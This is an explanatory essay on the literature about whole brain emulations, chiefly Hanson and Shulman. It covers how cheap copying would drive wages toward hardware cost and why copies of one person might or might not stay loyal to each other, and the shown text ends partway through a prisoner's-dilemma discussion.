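# Clans and superorganisms of copied minds: what the brain-emulation models claimed about loyalty, coordination and power

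## What a brain emulation is, and who first studied societies of copies

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, accurate enough that it behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one. Older texts call it an "upload"; the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book on the subject, calls it an "em". Because an emulation would be software, its owner could duplicate it, and one person could become a thousand workers who all remember the same childhood. Since the 1990s a few writers have tried to work out what kind of society would follow. They agree on most of the technology but disagree about whether copies of one person would stick together, and about how much a large family of them could achieve, or take over, if they did.

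### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, divides the task of emulating a brain into three parts. First, machines slice a brain and image the slices; the workshop consensus was that this would require a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then converts the images into an inventory of cells, synapses (the junctions between cells) and their properties. Finally, a computer runs the inventory as a model, in which each small part changes its state according to a local rule and the signals that reach it.

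People could build a brain emulation without knowing how a brain produces a thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer can port software without understanding what it does, provided she understands the language it was written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the builders would still need some higher-level understanding, to tell which data matter and to test whether the result works.

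They also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail. A chess program that picked the same moves as a particular grandmaster would simulate her play. An emulation of her would reach those moves through the same sequence of neural events, and it would also have her memories.

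How much detail an emulation needs is an open question, and the whole project depends on the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that details stop mattering below some level between the whole brain and the atom, much as one can follow a computer's logic without tracking the currents in its circuits. They concede that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Most workshop participants guessed that it lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each cell. By the roadmap's estimates, a real-time model of spiking neurons takes about a billion billion operations a second, a model that includes the electrical behaviour of each stretch of membrane takes ten thousand times more, and adding the cell's metabolism multiplies the requirement by another thousand. The roadmap estimates that a million dollars would first buy a computer able to run the least demanding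 of these models between 2019 and 2042, and the most demanding between 2044 and 2087. Anyone who reasons about a world of cheap copies is assuming that hardware can already run emulations at whatever level of detail turns out to be necessary.

An emulated brain also needs a connection to a real or virtual world. Hanson expected that an emulation without one would probably go mad or attempt suicide, though he thought crude eyes and fingers would be enough at first for work such as writing novels or doing mathematics. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing virtual world would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what the brain itself would need.

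The social models assume that an emulation can do a job with the memories, skills and temperament of the person whose brain was scanned, but they don't require it to be conscious. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explicitly sets aside the question of mental states, because an emulation that functions like a human could replace one at work either way. Hanson grants that some people will doubt that an emulation feels anything, and replies that it must at least act as if it feels, since it acts like the original. The economic arguments also don't depend on whether a copy really is the same person as its original. But the copies' own beliefs about this matter a great deal, because they affect what copies will give up for one another.

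### Copying, saving, speeding up and deleting

Hanson's and Shulman's arguments about groups of copies depend on four things that an operator can do to an emulation but nobody can do to a person.

An operator can copy an emulation exactly by reading out its state and writing it to blank hardware while the original keeps running. The copy has the same memories and habits of mind. It needs no childhood or training, so the number of workers can grow as fast as factories make hardware and somebody pays for it, which is why Hanson predicts falling wages. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls all the copies descended from one scanned human a "clan".

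She can also store a snapshot of herself and start fresh copies from it at any later time. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of experienced time. If a fire destroys the hardware, the latest snapshot can resume on another machine. Easy copying also makes theft dangerous. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves in hidden places.

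Emulations can run at different speeds, and Hanson assumes that the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. At a thousand times human speed, a year of experience takes a little under nine hours. His 1994 essay describes an emulation running at about 260 times human speed, which could control a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall that kept up with its thoughts. The body would use about 16 watts and glow in air.

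The operator can also delete an emulation, which frees the hardware for another. If the operator has saved the emulation's state, only what it has experienced since the save is lost. Shulman's main proposals for raising productivity require operators to copy and delete emulations freely, without objections from the copies about to be deleted.

The models mostly do not allow emulated minds to be redesigned or merged. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an emulation usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. An owner therefore cannot simply program loyalty into a worker, and has to find a suitable person to scan or shape the copies through experience and selection. Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, also points out that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine them into one mind with everything they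 learned.

### How two copies part ways

Hanson's usual example of an emulated worker is a contract lawyer. Suppose an operator copies her at nine on Monday morning. Both lawyers would give the same answers about her school, her last case or her opinion of her boss, because they share one history up to that minute. The first then spends the week on shipping contracts, and the second spends it with a client who lies to her. By Friday the first knows a good deal of maritime law and the second has become slower to trust people, though they still agree about everything that happened before Monday. If the operator now starts a third copy from Monday's saved state, that lawyer knows no maritime law, has never met the client, and trusts people as much as the other two did when the week began.

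Copies diverge mainly because they have different experiences, but they might diverge even in identical surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom note that noise and chaotic dynamics could make emulations of the same brain behave differently, though each would stay within the range expected of the original. Copies can also diverge quickly if one runs faster than the other. If the second lawyer ran at a thousand times human speed, she would have a full year of separate experience before six o'clock on Monday evening.

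How closely two members of a clan are related depends on how much each has experienced since they last shared a state. Some may have split an hour ago, while others share only a distant youth. Hanson saw in 1994 that people who copied themselves at many different times would produce a "zoo" of more and less similar beings, and that custom and law had no ready answer to questions such as which copies to punish for one copy's crime. The kind of drift that matters for loyalty is value divergence, in which experience changes what a copy wants as well as what she knows, as in the small case of the second lawyer's new distrust.

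### The assumption that emulations come first

Hanson's 1994 essay considered what would happen if designing intelligence from scratch turned out to be one of the hardest design problems there is. Hardware would keep improving anyway, so computers might match the brain in raw power well before anyone knew how to program them to match it in ability. Porting an existing mind to a computer would then be a quicker way to get machine intelligence.

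Hanson's argument depends heavily on emulations arriving before other human-level AI. If people already had loyal machines with human-level intelligence, he wrote, it would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and there would be hardly any point in working. An emulated lawyer would find no job. If emulations come first, human skill is still scarce, and the cheapest way to get more of it is to copy somebody who has it. *The Age of Em* estimates, from the rate of progress Hanson saw in other kinds of AI, that they would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived, leaving a substantial era of high demand for emulations' labour.

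Shulman's paper opens by attributing the expectation of emulations to "many scientists", but Shulman himself seems to have been less committed to it than that suggests. In the forum thread *[LINK] Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one reader objected that by the time people can back up their minds, other kinds of machines will be doing most of civilisation's cognitive work. A commenter writing as the paper's author replied that he too thought emulation probably would not come first, but that the paper explored what would follow if it did, and that some of its points would apply to other cases. I think this is the right way to read the whole literature. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the emulation economy will ever exist, but it does not affect the reasoning about how copies of a person would treat each other.

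Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of the brain's electrical behaviour are detailed enough, and they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recording, mapping and simulation had all advanced substantially by October 2025, and models of the roundworm *C. elegans* could reproduce specific behaviours. But no method had simultaneously captured the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any organism.

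### The texts, from 1994 to 2018

Hanson dated his essay 8 March 1994 and published it in *Extropy*, a small futurist magazine. He asked what would happen to population, wages and human values once workers could be duplicated as fast as hardware could be built. In the few lines he wrote about families of copies, he guessed that some "might be very loyal, while others might fight constantly", and added that a large family would at least find it easy to agree on who should represent it in a legislature.

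The philosopher Nick Bostrom followed in 2004 with *The Future of Human Evolution*. According to Shulman, it asked whether unrestrained competition among emulations could remove most of what humans value from the future, including happiness, conscious experience and humour. Bostrom then helped to organise work on the engineering of emulations. The Oxford workshop of May 2007, which Hanson attended, deliberately avoided social consequences and the philosophy of identity, on the view that those discussions would go better once the brain was better understood. The 2008 roadmap mentions that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact and cites Hanson, then turns to technical matters such as microscopy.

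Carl Shulman, then an independent scholar with support from the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, gave a talk at Oxford on 27 January 2010 and published a paper the same year. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) compared groups of related programs to social insects and to the cells of a body. He asked whether competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls the seven-page paper a very brief sketch.

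Hanson replied in early October 2011, judging by the year and month in the post's original address and a link to it from 5 October listed in the thread *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He asked whether the benefits of shared values outweigh their drawbacks, given that property, contracts and trade already let strangers coordinate. He also suggested that the institute's preoccupation with a single all-powerful mind had influenced Shulman's conclusions. The reader who opened a forum thread about the reply called this remark unfair.

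*The Age of Em* appeared on 1 June 2016, and a revised paperback with 18 percent more text followed on 5 June 2018. In it, Hanson used standard social science to work out what daily life, business and politics would look like in a world of cheap emulations. The book is by far the most detailed of these works, but none of these writers had a copied person to observe. They argued from economics, evolutionary biology and what people know about families, firms and identical twins, and much of the disagreement between Hanson and Shulman is about which of those comparisons fits.

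All of this work concerns whether copies of one person would be loyal to each other, how far they could coordinate, and whether that coordination would give them power over everyone else.

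## How cheap copying lets a few people's copies fill the labour market

Hanson argued in 1994 that if people can freely copy an emulation, pay in her line of work will fall until it barely covers the hardware she runs on, and copies of her will make up a large share of the workers. Most of what he later wrote about clans builds on this argument. It requires a few capable people who agree to be copied, investors who will lend to them, and factories that can keep making computers. It doesn't require the copies to be loyal to one another, or even to like one another.

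### The contract lawyer and her loan

Suppose the contract lawyer doesn't care whether more people like her exist, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. She will keep her house, her husband and her job, and the copy will start with none of them. Hanson thinks she would plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. That might only require that a lawyer's wages, plus interest on any savings the copy starts with, cover some minimum standard of living.

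The copy doesn't need savings, though. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, she can start life in debt for her own brain and body, repay the loan from her wages, and still be glad to exist. Any investor could lend the money, so the original's wealth does not limit how many copies she makes. The original may enjoy the company of copies or resent them as competitors. Such feelings change the income at which she would agree to make copies, but Hanson assumes that she has some such threshold.

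Each new copy looks for legal work and so pushes down the pay of all lawyers. The lawyer keeps making copies while pay exceeds her threshold, as does every emulated lawyer who reasons the same way. Many emulations, perhaps most, may refuse to think this way, but that hardly affects pay, because those who accept can supply as many lawyers as clients will hire. Pay therefore falls to near the lowest wage that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. Hanson counts that wage per unit of work, so a lawyer who asks for 60 a day and drafts twice as many contracts undercuts one who asks for 50.

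In an invented example, a million human lawyers each earn 200 a day, and clients spend a fixed 200 million a day on legal work. Running an emulated lawyer costs 50 a day, including power, cooling and the instalments on her hardware. The first copies each make a profit of almost 150 a day, so investors are keen to finance more. With a million copies at work, there are 2 million lawyers earning 100 each, and copying is still profitable. It stops being profitable at 4 million lawyers earning 50 each, when clients get four times as many lawyers for the same money. If all the human lawyers stayed on at that wage, the other 3 million could be copies of one person. If the humans need 100 a day to live, they leave as pay drops below 100, and copies replace them until all 4 million lawyers are emulations.

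The fixed wage bill is a simplification. In a passage Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that emulations would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than people do, because lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors. If total spending on lawyers rises as they get cheaper, their number grows past 4 million, but their pay still ends up at 50.

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson gave the wage for any type of job as the sum of the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training one emulation divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Copying makes the training cost almost disappear. If 3 million copies split the cost of a 300,000 legal education, each owes 0.10. Emulations can therefore also enter trades that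 none of them knows. One copy borrows to learn the trade, and her own copies repay the loan. The extra payoff matters more than the training cost, because a clan with a trade to itself could keep wages high by making fewer copies.

Copying also removes most of the premium for talent. A brilliant lawyer earns more than an average one today because brilliant lawyers are scarce, but that scarcity ends once anyone can run a million copies of her.

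### Who is still willing at 50 a day

Hanson concedes that few people who would make productive emulations would work for bare subsistence. If people's values stayed fixed and every kind of person were copied equally, this reluctance would stop pay from falling well before it reached the cost of hardware. But falling pay changes who gets copied. At 60 a day, for example, only people content with 60 or less are still making copies. The few original people who value life even when it is hard therefore account for more and more of the population, and the typical emulation comes to share their outlook without anyone changing their mind.

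Investors speed this up. A copy content to live on 50 a day can repay more of her wages than one who needs 90, so an investor choosing whom to finance will look for capable people with, in Hanson's words, "the most extreme and pliable values". Copying also passes on a person's outlook far more reliably than raising a child does. Hanson thought investors might even use drugs or torture on a copy, restarting her from the same saved state until something worked. He did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

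Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return on what they spend, whether on more copies, new skills or rest. A clan that copied itself excessively because it liked being numerous would outgrow the others for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and numbers. Leisure would survive where it raised earnings enough to cover its cost. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that emulations might work 12 hours of each subjective day. They would have little to spare, but those in virtual reality would have no hunger, cold or illness, so people might accept a subsistence wage there that they would refuse in a human body.

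In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan objected that employers would choose "robot-like humans" to emulate, and that this makes Hanson's chapters on emulations' love lives and religion silly. Hanson accepts part of this, since he expects most emulations to be workaholics with the ability of Olympic medallists or heads of state. But investors in his scenario can't redesign a mind. They can only choose among the kinds of people who exist, and even the most single-minded of those have friends and lovers. If Caplan is right, the book's account of private life is weaker, but the wage argument is stronger, because robot-like workers would accept lower pay.

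### The advantage of being scanned early

In 1994 Hanson argued that the first few people scanned would keep a lasting lead if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing emulation, and if hardware were so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation with a one-month head start would gain about 80 years of experience. An employer would then choose between a veteran with a record and an unproven newcomer who is expensive to scan. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

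He concluded from this that anyone worried about inequality between clans should, if anything, want scanning to come sooner. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while governments delay scanning, so a longer delay gives the first people scanned a larger advantage.

But the lead may not last. Hanson later argued that minds grow inflexible with experience, and that within a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones. He also expects the first scans, which would destroy the brain, to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to be of young people who learn better. A clan founded by a fifty-year-old could therefore lose its place to one founded by a promising student. Hanson told the science writer Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he was already too old to have a chance of founding a successful clan.

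### A thousand clans, and wages within a factor of four

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that by the time investors have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs, and have a thousand useful tweaks to apply to their minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware and supporting utilities. He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans.

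The number of people scanned affects wages by changing the payoff needed to attract a second competitor. If only three lawyers are scanned, the best might be far better than the second best and could charge well above her costs. With a thousand people scanned and a thousand ways to tweak each one, there are a million candidates, and the best two are likely to be nearly equal, so neither can charge much more than her costs.

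With hardware at 50 a day, a factor of four still allows any wage up to 200, which is what the human lawyers originally earned. Hanson attributes the human lawyers' ruin to cheap hardware. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he writes that emulations quickly dominate the economy once renting one costs substantially less than a human needs to live on. In 2006, he used a dollar a year as an illustrative wage for emulations.

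The figure of a thousand clans comes from how employers would choose whom to copy. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, compares emulations with software, where a firm trains one and then makes millions of copies, so each kind of task usually has only a limited number of sources. Firms choosing from seven billion people would pick the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable. Hanson wrote of a few dozen people in 1994, and in the 2012 talk he imagined a few hundred supplying most of the population. He gave Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, the same figure of a few hundred in the year that his book gave a thousand. He explains in the book that he chose its parameter values either because they seemed most likely or because they were simple to work with. The thousand is best read as an order of magnitude, and the argument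 would be much the same with 300 clans or 3,000.

### An economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks or months, compared with about every 15 years in the industrial era. His basic reason is that factories today can make machines quickly but cannot make people to use them. A worker who already has 500 machines produces little more with another 500. If factories can also make the workers, human population growth no longer limits output.

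Hanson estimates the speed of growth in two ways. He first asks how long a factory takes today to produce its own mass in goods, which gives a few weeks. He then extrapolates from history. According to the second chapter of *The Age of Em*, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each transition multiplied the growth rate by between 64 and 256, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson calls these "clearly fantastic predictions", and notes that the pattern is based on a few data points and that its causes are poorly understood. There have been only two such jumps since humans appeared, so the historical method is very weak evidence for any particular speed.

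Years before the book, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had worked out a more conventional growth model that gave slower results. The model's growth rate is

$$g = \frac{a + s_H h + s_C c}{1 - s_K - s_C}$$

where $a$ is general technical progress (1 percent a year), $h$ is human population growth (1.5 percent) and $c$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35 percent a year, which halves their price every two years). The weights $s_H$, $s_C$ and $s_K$ measure how much human labour, computers and all other capital contribute to production. With weights of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5, the economy grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. Once machines can do all human work, labour's weight passes to computers, so that $s_H$ falls to zero and $s_C$ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 percent a year, and the economy doubles in 18 months. Raising the weights by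 a fifth brings this below six months.

Hanson called his parameter choices conservative, but he also assumed that factories produce capital instantly and that it never wears out, both of which make growth look faster. More recent estimates that allow for physical production are close to the 18-month figure. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on what each American industry buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy with no other technical progress could double in about a year, or about two years if its owners saved at moderate rates. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively puts the doubling time for robots that build robots with current physical technology at around a year "rather than a month or a decade". Better technology could speed this up. A doubling time of about a year has better support than Hanson's factory estimate of a few weeks, which is probably so much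 shorter because a single factory can turn out its own weight in goods quickly, while an economy also has to reproduce the mines, power stations and buildings that supply it.

### If hardware is scarce or the law limits copying

The wage argument still holds if growth is slow, but it changes if factories can't keep up with demand for hardware. Suppose there are only enough computers for 500,000 emulated lawyers. With the million humans still working, lawyers earn about 133 a day. People willing to live on very little still compete for the 500,000 places, so the owners of the computers can raise the rent until it takes most of a copy's wage. The copies are as poor as Hanson predicts, the hardware's owners become rich, and the human lawyers keep two thirds of their old income until factories catch up. How easily hardware production can expand therefore affects how fast humans lose their jobs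 much more than whether emulations live at subsistence.

Hanson also assumes that nobody stops people from making copies. He treats light regulation as the simplest baseline to analyse, and says he is not recommending it. James Hughes, a bioethicist who had attacked the 1994 essay as a "dismal, elitist utopia", argued with him about this by email in the spring of 2006. Hughes wanted limits on copying and suggested laws like those that already protect human workers, such as a rule that emulations must spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on their own enrichment.

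Hanson replied that any policy which raised emulations' pay far above the cost of creating them would do so by preventing most of them from existing. In the lawyer example, a minimum wage of 100 a day would mean 2 million lawyers instead of 4 million. Hughes agreed with much of the economics, including this effect, but did not mind it because he thinks that only people who already exist have rights. Hanson leans towards counting people who might exist, and thinks that creating someone whose life is worth living is a good thing.

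They also disagreed about whether anyone could enforce such a law. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulators holding pay above ten times its unregulated level, since the reward for cheating rises with the gap. His blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves* describes emulations who cost $10 a year to run and earn $100. Many people would be tempted to run hidden copies as slaves, and finding them might mean inspecting every object large enough to hold a computer. At subsistence wages a slave earns her owner almost nothing, so Hanson regards low pay as the more reliable protection against slavery. A country that alone held wages up would also lose business to others.

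The limit of ten times is Hanson's intuition, and he gave no calculation for it in the debate. Inspection should also be somewhat easier in the emulation economy he describes, because most of the hardware sits in a few dense cities that draw in large amounts of iced water for cooling. Inspectors could see most of that economy, and hidden copies would be a small illegal trade. Competition between countries is harder to answer, and Hanson accepts in the book that strong global coordination could prevent the low-wage outcome if it came with strong surveillance.

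### Whether enough people volunteer, and whether one kind of mind will do

In the passage Caplan quotes from the book, Hanson attaches two conditions to the wage argument: enough emulations must be willing to copy themselves into new jobs, and they must not have organised to avoid competing. He thinks the first can be met because each trade needs only a few people who are both excellent at the work and content with very little, and billions of people are available to scan. This condition is harder to meet at the start. If the first scans destroy the brain, living volunteers may be scarce, and Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early emulations might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies were frozen after death in the hope of revival. With so few candidates, the only good lawyer among them could charge well above the cost of her hardware. The wage argument applies once scanning is common,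 and gives little indication of how long that takes.

Many jobs also need people who think differently from one another. Hanson granted in 1994 that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades, because its members would tend to have the same ideas. He thought contract law was different, since a client who has dealt with one copy knows what to expect from the next. In his later work, he expects teams to combine people with different thinking styles and usually to include only one member of any clan. Demand for variety makes room for more clans, and one of his variations on his main scenario has many more of them. But this demand raises pay only where a way of thinking is so rare that no second clan can offer it.

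### People who own shares and people who own nothing

Human workers compete directly with emulations and lose in most jobs. Hanson told Klein that people would still do many jobs better than a machine very unlike them, but that emulations resemble people so closely that if they are much better at any job, they are probably better at nearly all of them. In 1994 he expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. People might also keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. In Hanson's growth model, if such jobs keep a weight of 0.05 in production, the economy doubles in 27 months instead of 18, and human wages rise along with it.

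Most people would have to live on what they own. Wages would fall, but total wealth would grow quickly, because the things workers use, such as land, buildings and company shares, become more valuable when there are more workers. In 1994 Hanson recommended holding a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, so that a large part of emulations' wages would come back to human shareholders as loan repayments. He compares humans to today's retirees, who no longer work. The rest of society could rob retirees but doesn't, because that would threaten the property rules that everybody else relies on.

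Caplan accepted this part, but thought Hanson had made it sound worse than it was. He complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson writes of robots dominating the world and sidelining ordinary humans, even though biological humans have a great life on Hanson's own account. In an earlier conversation, which Caplan reported on Econlib, the two had agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, but that humans would still consume well above that level.

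How much a person must own to live on savings depends on the growth rate. Hanson says that if the economy doubles every week, so does a portfolio, and a small sum soon becomes a comfortable fortune. Suppose someone has 10,000 in savings, spends 20,000 a year, and earns returns that match the economy's growth. If the economy doubles every month, she is soon rich. If it doubles every year, which is the better-supported figure, she runs out of money in about seven months and would have needed nearly 29,000 at the start. Even the assumption that her savings keep pace with the economy is optimistic, because Hanson expects the human share of total wealth to shrink, so human savings would grow more slowly than the economy.

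People whose only asset is their ability to work have no such protection, and they include most of the billions of poor people Hughes had in mind. People with a single asset of the wrong kind are also exposed, and Hanson blamed tax laws that encourage families to put everything into a house. He proposed letting people sell part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, and thought politicians would do better to tax emulations and compensate the losers than to ban copying. But he knew that governments often fail to make such bargains, and that this tax would take from poor emulations to pay humans who are richer per person. Hughes wanted a basic income guaranteed to everyone. Hanson told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that charity from emulations might mainly be an offer to become one.

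## Why copies of one person might be loyal to each other, and why they might not

The larger claims about clans, such as that their members would keep each other's secrets or accept deletion for each other's sake, depend on loyalty, but Hanson's wage argument doesn't. A copy might help another because she regards the other as herself, or because both want the same thing for the world. She might also belong to a lineage that prospered by helping its own members, or expect the other copy to choose whatever she chooses. A copy can have one of these reasons without the rest, and some wear off much faster than others.

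### Whether a copy would see another copy as herself

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is relation R, not personal identity. Relation R is, in the words Shulman quotes, "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. For example, a woman of sixty may remember nothing of being five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being twenty.

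The contract lawyer is copied on Monday morning. By Friday both lawyers remember that morning and have carried out plans she made before she was copied. Monday's lawyer stands in relation R to both of them, so if Parfit is right she has as much reason to care about each as anyone has to care about her own future. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, compares such cases to fission, in which one person survives as two. He thinks this is the best reply for someone who believes that people survive uploading and must explain cases where the original brain survives too.

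The two Friday lawyers are related to each other differently, because neither remembers or planned the other's week. The only link between them runs back to Monday morning and then forward along the other branch. Relation R is meant to explain why people care about what they will become, and it isn't obvious that this concern should extend to someone who merely shares their past.

Chalmers gives two examples that suggest a copy would not be the same person as the original. In the first, he has a molecule-for-molecule twin with the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers dies, though the twin's survival might be some consolation. In the second, a scan leaves his brain intact, so a biological Dave and a digital Dave are both alive. He expects the biological one to regard himself as the real Dave, with a right to Dave's friends and possessions, and to regard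 the other as at best a side branch. A clan's first quarrel could therefore be over property, as early as the day of the scan.

As evidence that people might take a broader view, Shulman cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Of 931 philosophers, 337 accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, 290 towards the view that she dies, and 304 gave some other answer (Carroll 2009, *Who Are You?*). Opinion depended heavily on what the philosophers thought a person is. Chalmers, whose overall figures differ slightly, reports that those with a psychological theory of identity favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, while those with a biological theory favoured death by 70 percent to 12.

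When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020, 35 percent chose survival and 40 percent chose death. This time they invited a much wider group of philosophers and counted only those who answered the question, so the difference doesn't show that philosophers changed their minds. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which is closer to the case discussed here. On that question, 27 percent thought the person would survive and 54 percent thought she would die.

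Shulman concedes that the question of whether a person survives teletransportation is about her "descendants", not about "copy-siblings" who split from a common ancestor. Teletransportation leaves only one person, so she has no copy to compete with. A philosopher could be sure she would survive it and still see no reason to give half her savings to a duplicate who stepped out of a second machine.

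Restoring an emulation from a saved state falls between the two cases. Someone deletes the lawyer on Tuesday night and starts a new copy from Monday night's snapshot. The new copy remembers nothing of Tuesday, so she is strictly the deleted lawyer's sibling, not her successor. Hanson thought many people would dread this as death, while others would think it hardly worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Shulman makes the same comparison. People who accept it already identify with a sibling, as long as the two separated recently and are not both alive.

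Clans do not depend on most philosophers or most people holding this view, because investors can choose to scan those who do. But people may not act on their beliefs about identity. Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive destructive uploading, but says he would still hesitate to undergo it. He also expects that once people have friends who uploaded gradually and seem unchanged, the belief that the process killed them will seem faintly ridiculous. Surveys of people who have never met a copy are weak evidence either way.

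### Wanting the same thing, and wanting it for oneself

Suppose a client leaves a bonus of 10,000, and the firm can give it to either a lawyer or her copy, but not both. If the lawyer cares only about relieving famine, she loses nothing when the copy gets the bonus, because the copy will send it to the same charity she would have chosen. If she wants a bigger flat, she loses the whole benefit of the bonus, because the copy will buy a flat for herself. Most people are somewhere in between. If the lawyer would give a tenth of any windfall to famine relief and spend the rest on herself, the copy will give 1,000 to famine relief, as the lawyer wanted, and spend the other 9,000 on herself.

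The two selfish lawyers have exactly the same character. Each says she wants "a bigger flat for me", but "me" refers to a different person each time. Copying a selfish person therefore produces two people with opposed goals, and their similarity can sharpen the conflict. In Hanson's example, the original lawyer keeps her husband when she makes a copy, but the copy remembers the same wedding and loves the same man.

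Shulman appeals to people's aims as well as their sense of identity. He argues that even people with a narrow idea of who they are might accept deletion for the sake of something they value. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, might endorse replacing one emulation with another who will do more good. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take over her projects and commitments. That condition suggests that even the soldier is not wholly impartial, and that she accepts death more easily because a copy will look after her children or finish her work.

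Even impartial copies can come into conflict. Suppose that after her week with a client who lied to her, the second lawyer decides the famine charity is dishonest. She still wants to relieve famine, so she now wants to keep the bonus away from her sister. Copies with the same aims will make the same plans only if they also agree about the facts, and they start learning different facts as soon as they separate.

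Still, shared aims are probably the most durable ground for loyalty. Copies should feel less like the same person as they build up separate memories, but two who separated twenty years ago can be allies if both still want to end famine. Strangers who work for the same charity can be allies for the same reason, so this loyalty doesn't depend on copying. Copying does add confidence, because someone who knows she is sincere when she is copied knows that her copy is sincere at that moment too.

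### Which copies would spread

Evolutionary biology offers a reason to expect loyalty that doesn't depend on what anybody believes about identity. Its standard account of help between relatives is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A tendency to help relatives spreads when

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is what the help costs the helper, $b$ is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. For full sisters $r$ is one half, so help spreads if the recipient gains more than twice what the helper loses. For clones $r$ is 1, and help spreads if it does any net good at all.

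Applying the rule to emulations means counting copies instead of children and dispositions instead of genes. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, describe kin selection as individuals with the same strategy meeting each other more often than chance would predict. A clan fits this description because when a lawyer who helps her copies makes more of them, they are helpers too, so her help goes mostly to other helpers.

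Suppose that hardware for one new copy costs 100 and that each copy saves 10 a month, so a clan that spends its savings on copies grows by 10 percent a month. In a second clan of the same size, each member also gives up 2 a month to save another member 3, and receives the same help in return. Each member then saves 11 a month, and the clan grows by 11 percent a month. The second clan is only about 1 percent larger after one month, but about 1.7 times as large after five years and nearly nine times as large after twenty.

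Hamilton's rule therefore predicts which dispositions become common after many rounds of copying, not how the first emulations will feel. The lawyer's feelings about relatives evolved in ancestors who had sisters and cousins but rarely an identical twin. She brings those feelings, whatever they turn out to be, to the first meeting with her copy. The rule starts to matter only if some people feel more warmly toward their copies than others do, and those people then make more copies.

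Selection can also work against loyalty inside a clan. Suppose one member of the generous clan, after a bad year, still accepts the 3 each month but stops giving the 2. She saves 13. If she can spend it on copies of herself, and they share her new attitude, her branch grows faster than any of the generous ones. She still has the same face and childhood as the sisters helping her, but she no longer shares their disposition to help, so $r$ for that disposition has fallen below 1.

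In models by Ale and colleagues, a little reciprocity between partners who are likely to recognise each other greatly reduces how closely related they must be to cooperate. Copies who keep records of who helped whom, and stop helping those who never help in return, could therefore stay loyal even after drifting somewhat apart. But their loyalty would then depend partly on reciprocity, which strangers can also practise.

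### Choosing alongside someone who thinks alike

The last reason concerns selfish copies, who neither care about nor identify with each other. Suppose the two lawyers work in separate offices with overlapping clients. Each must decide, without talking to the other, whether to poach the other's clients. The payoffs, in thousands, form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

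| | Second lawyer respects | Second lawyer poaches |
|---|---|---|
| **First lawyer respects** | 3 each | First gets 0, second gets 5 |
| **First lawyer poaches** | First gets 5, second gets 0 | 1 each |

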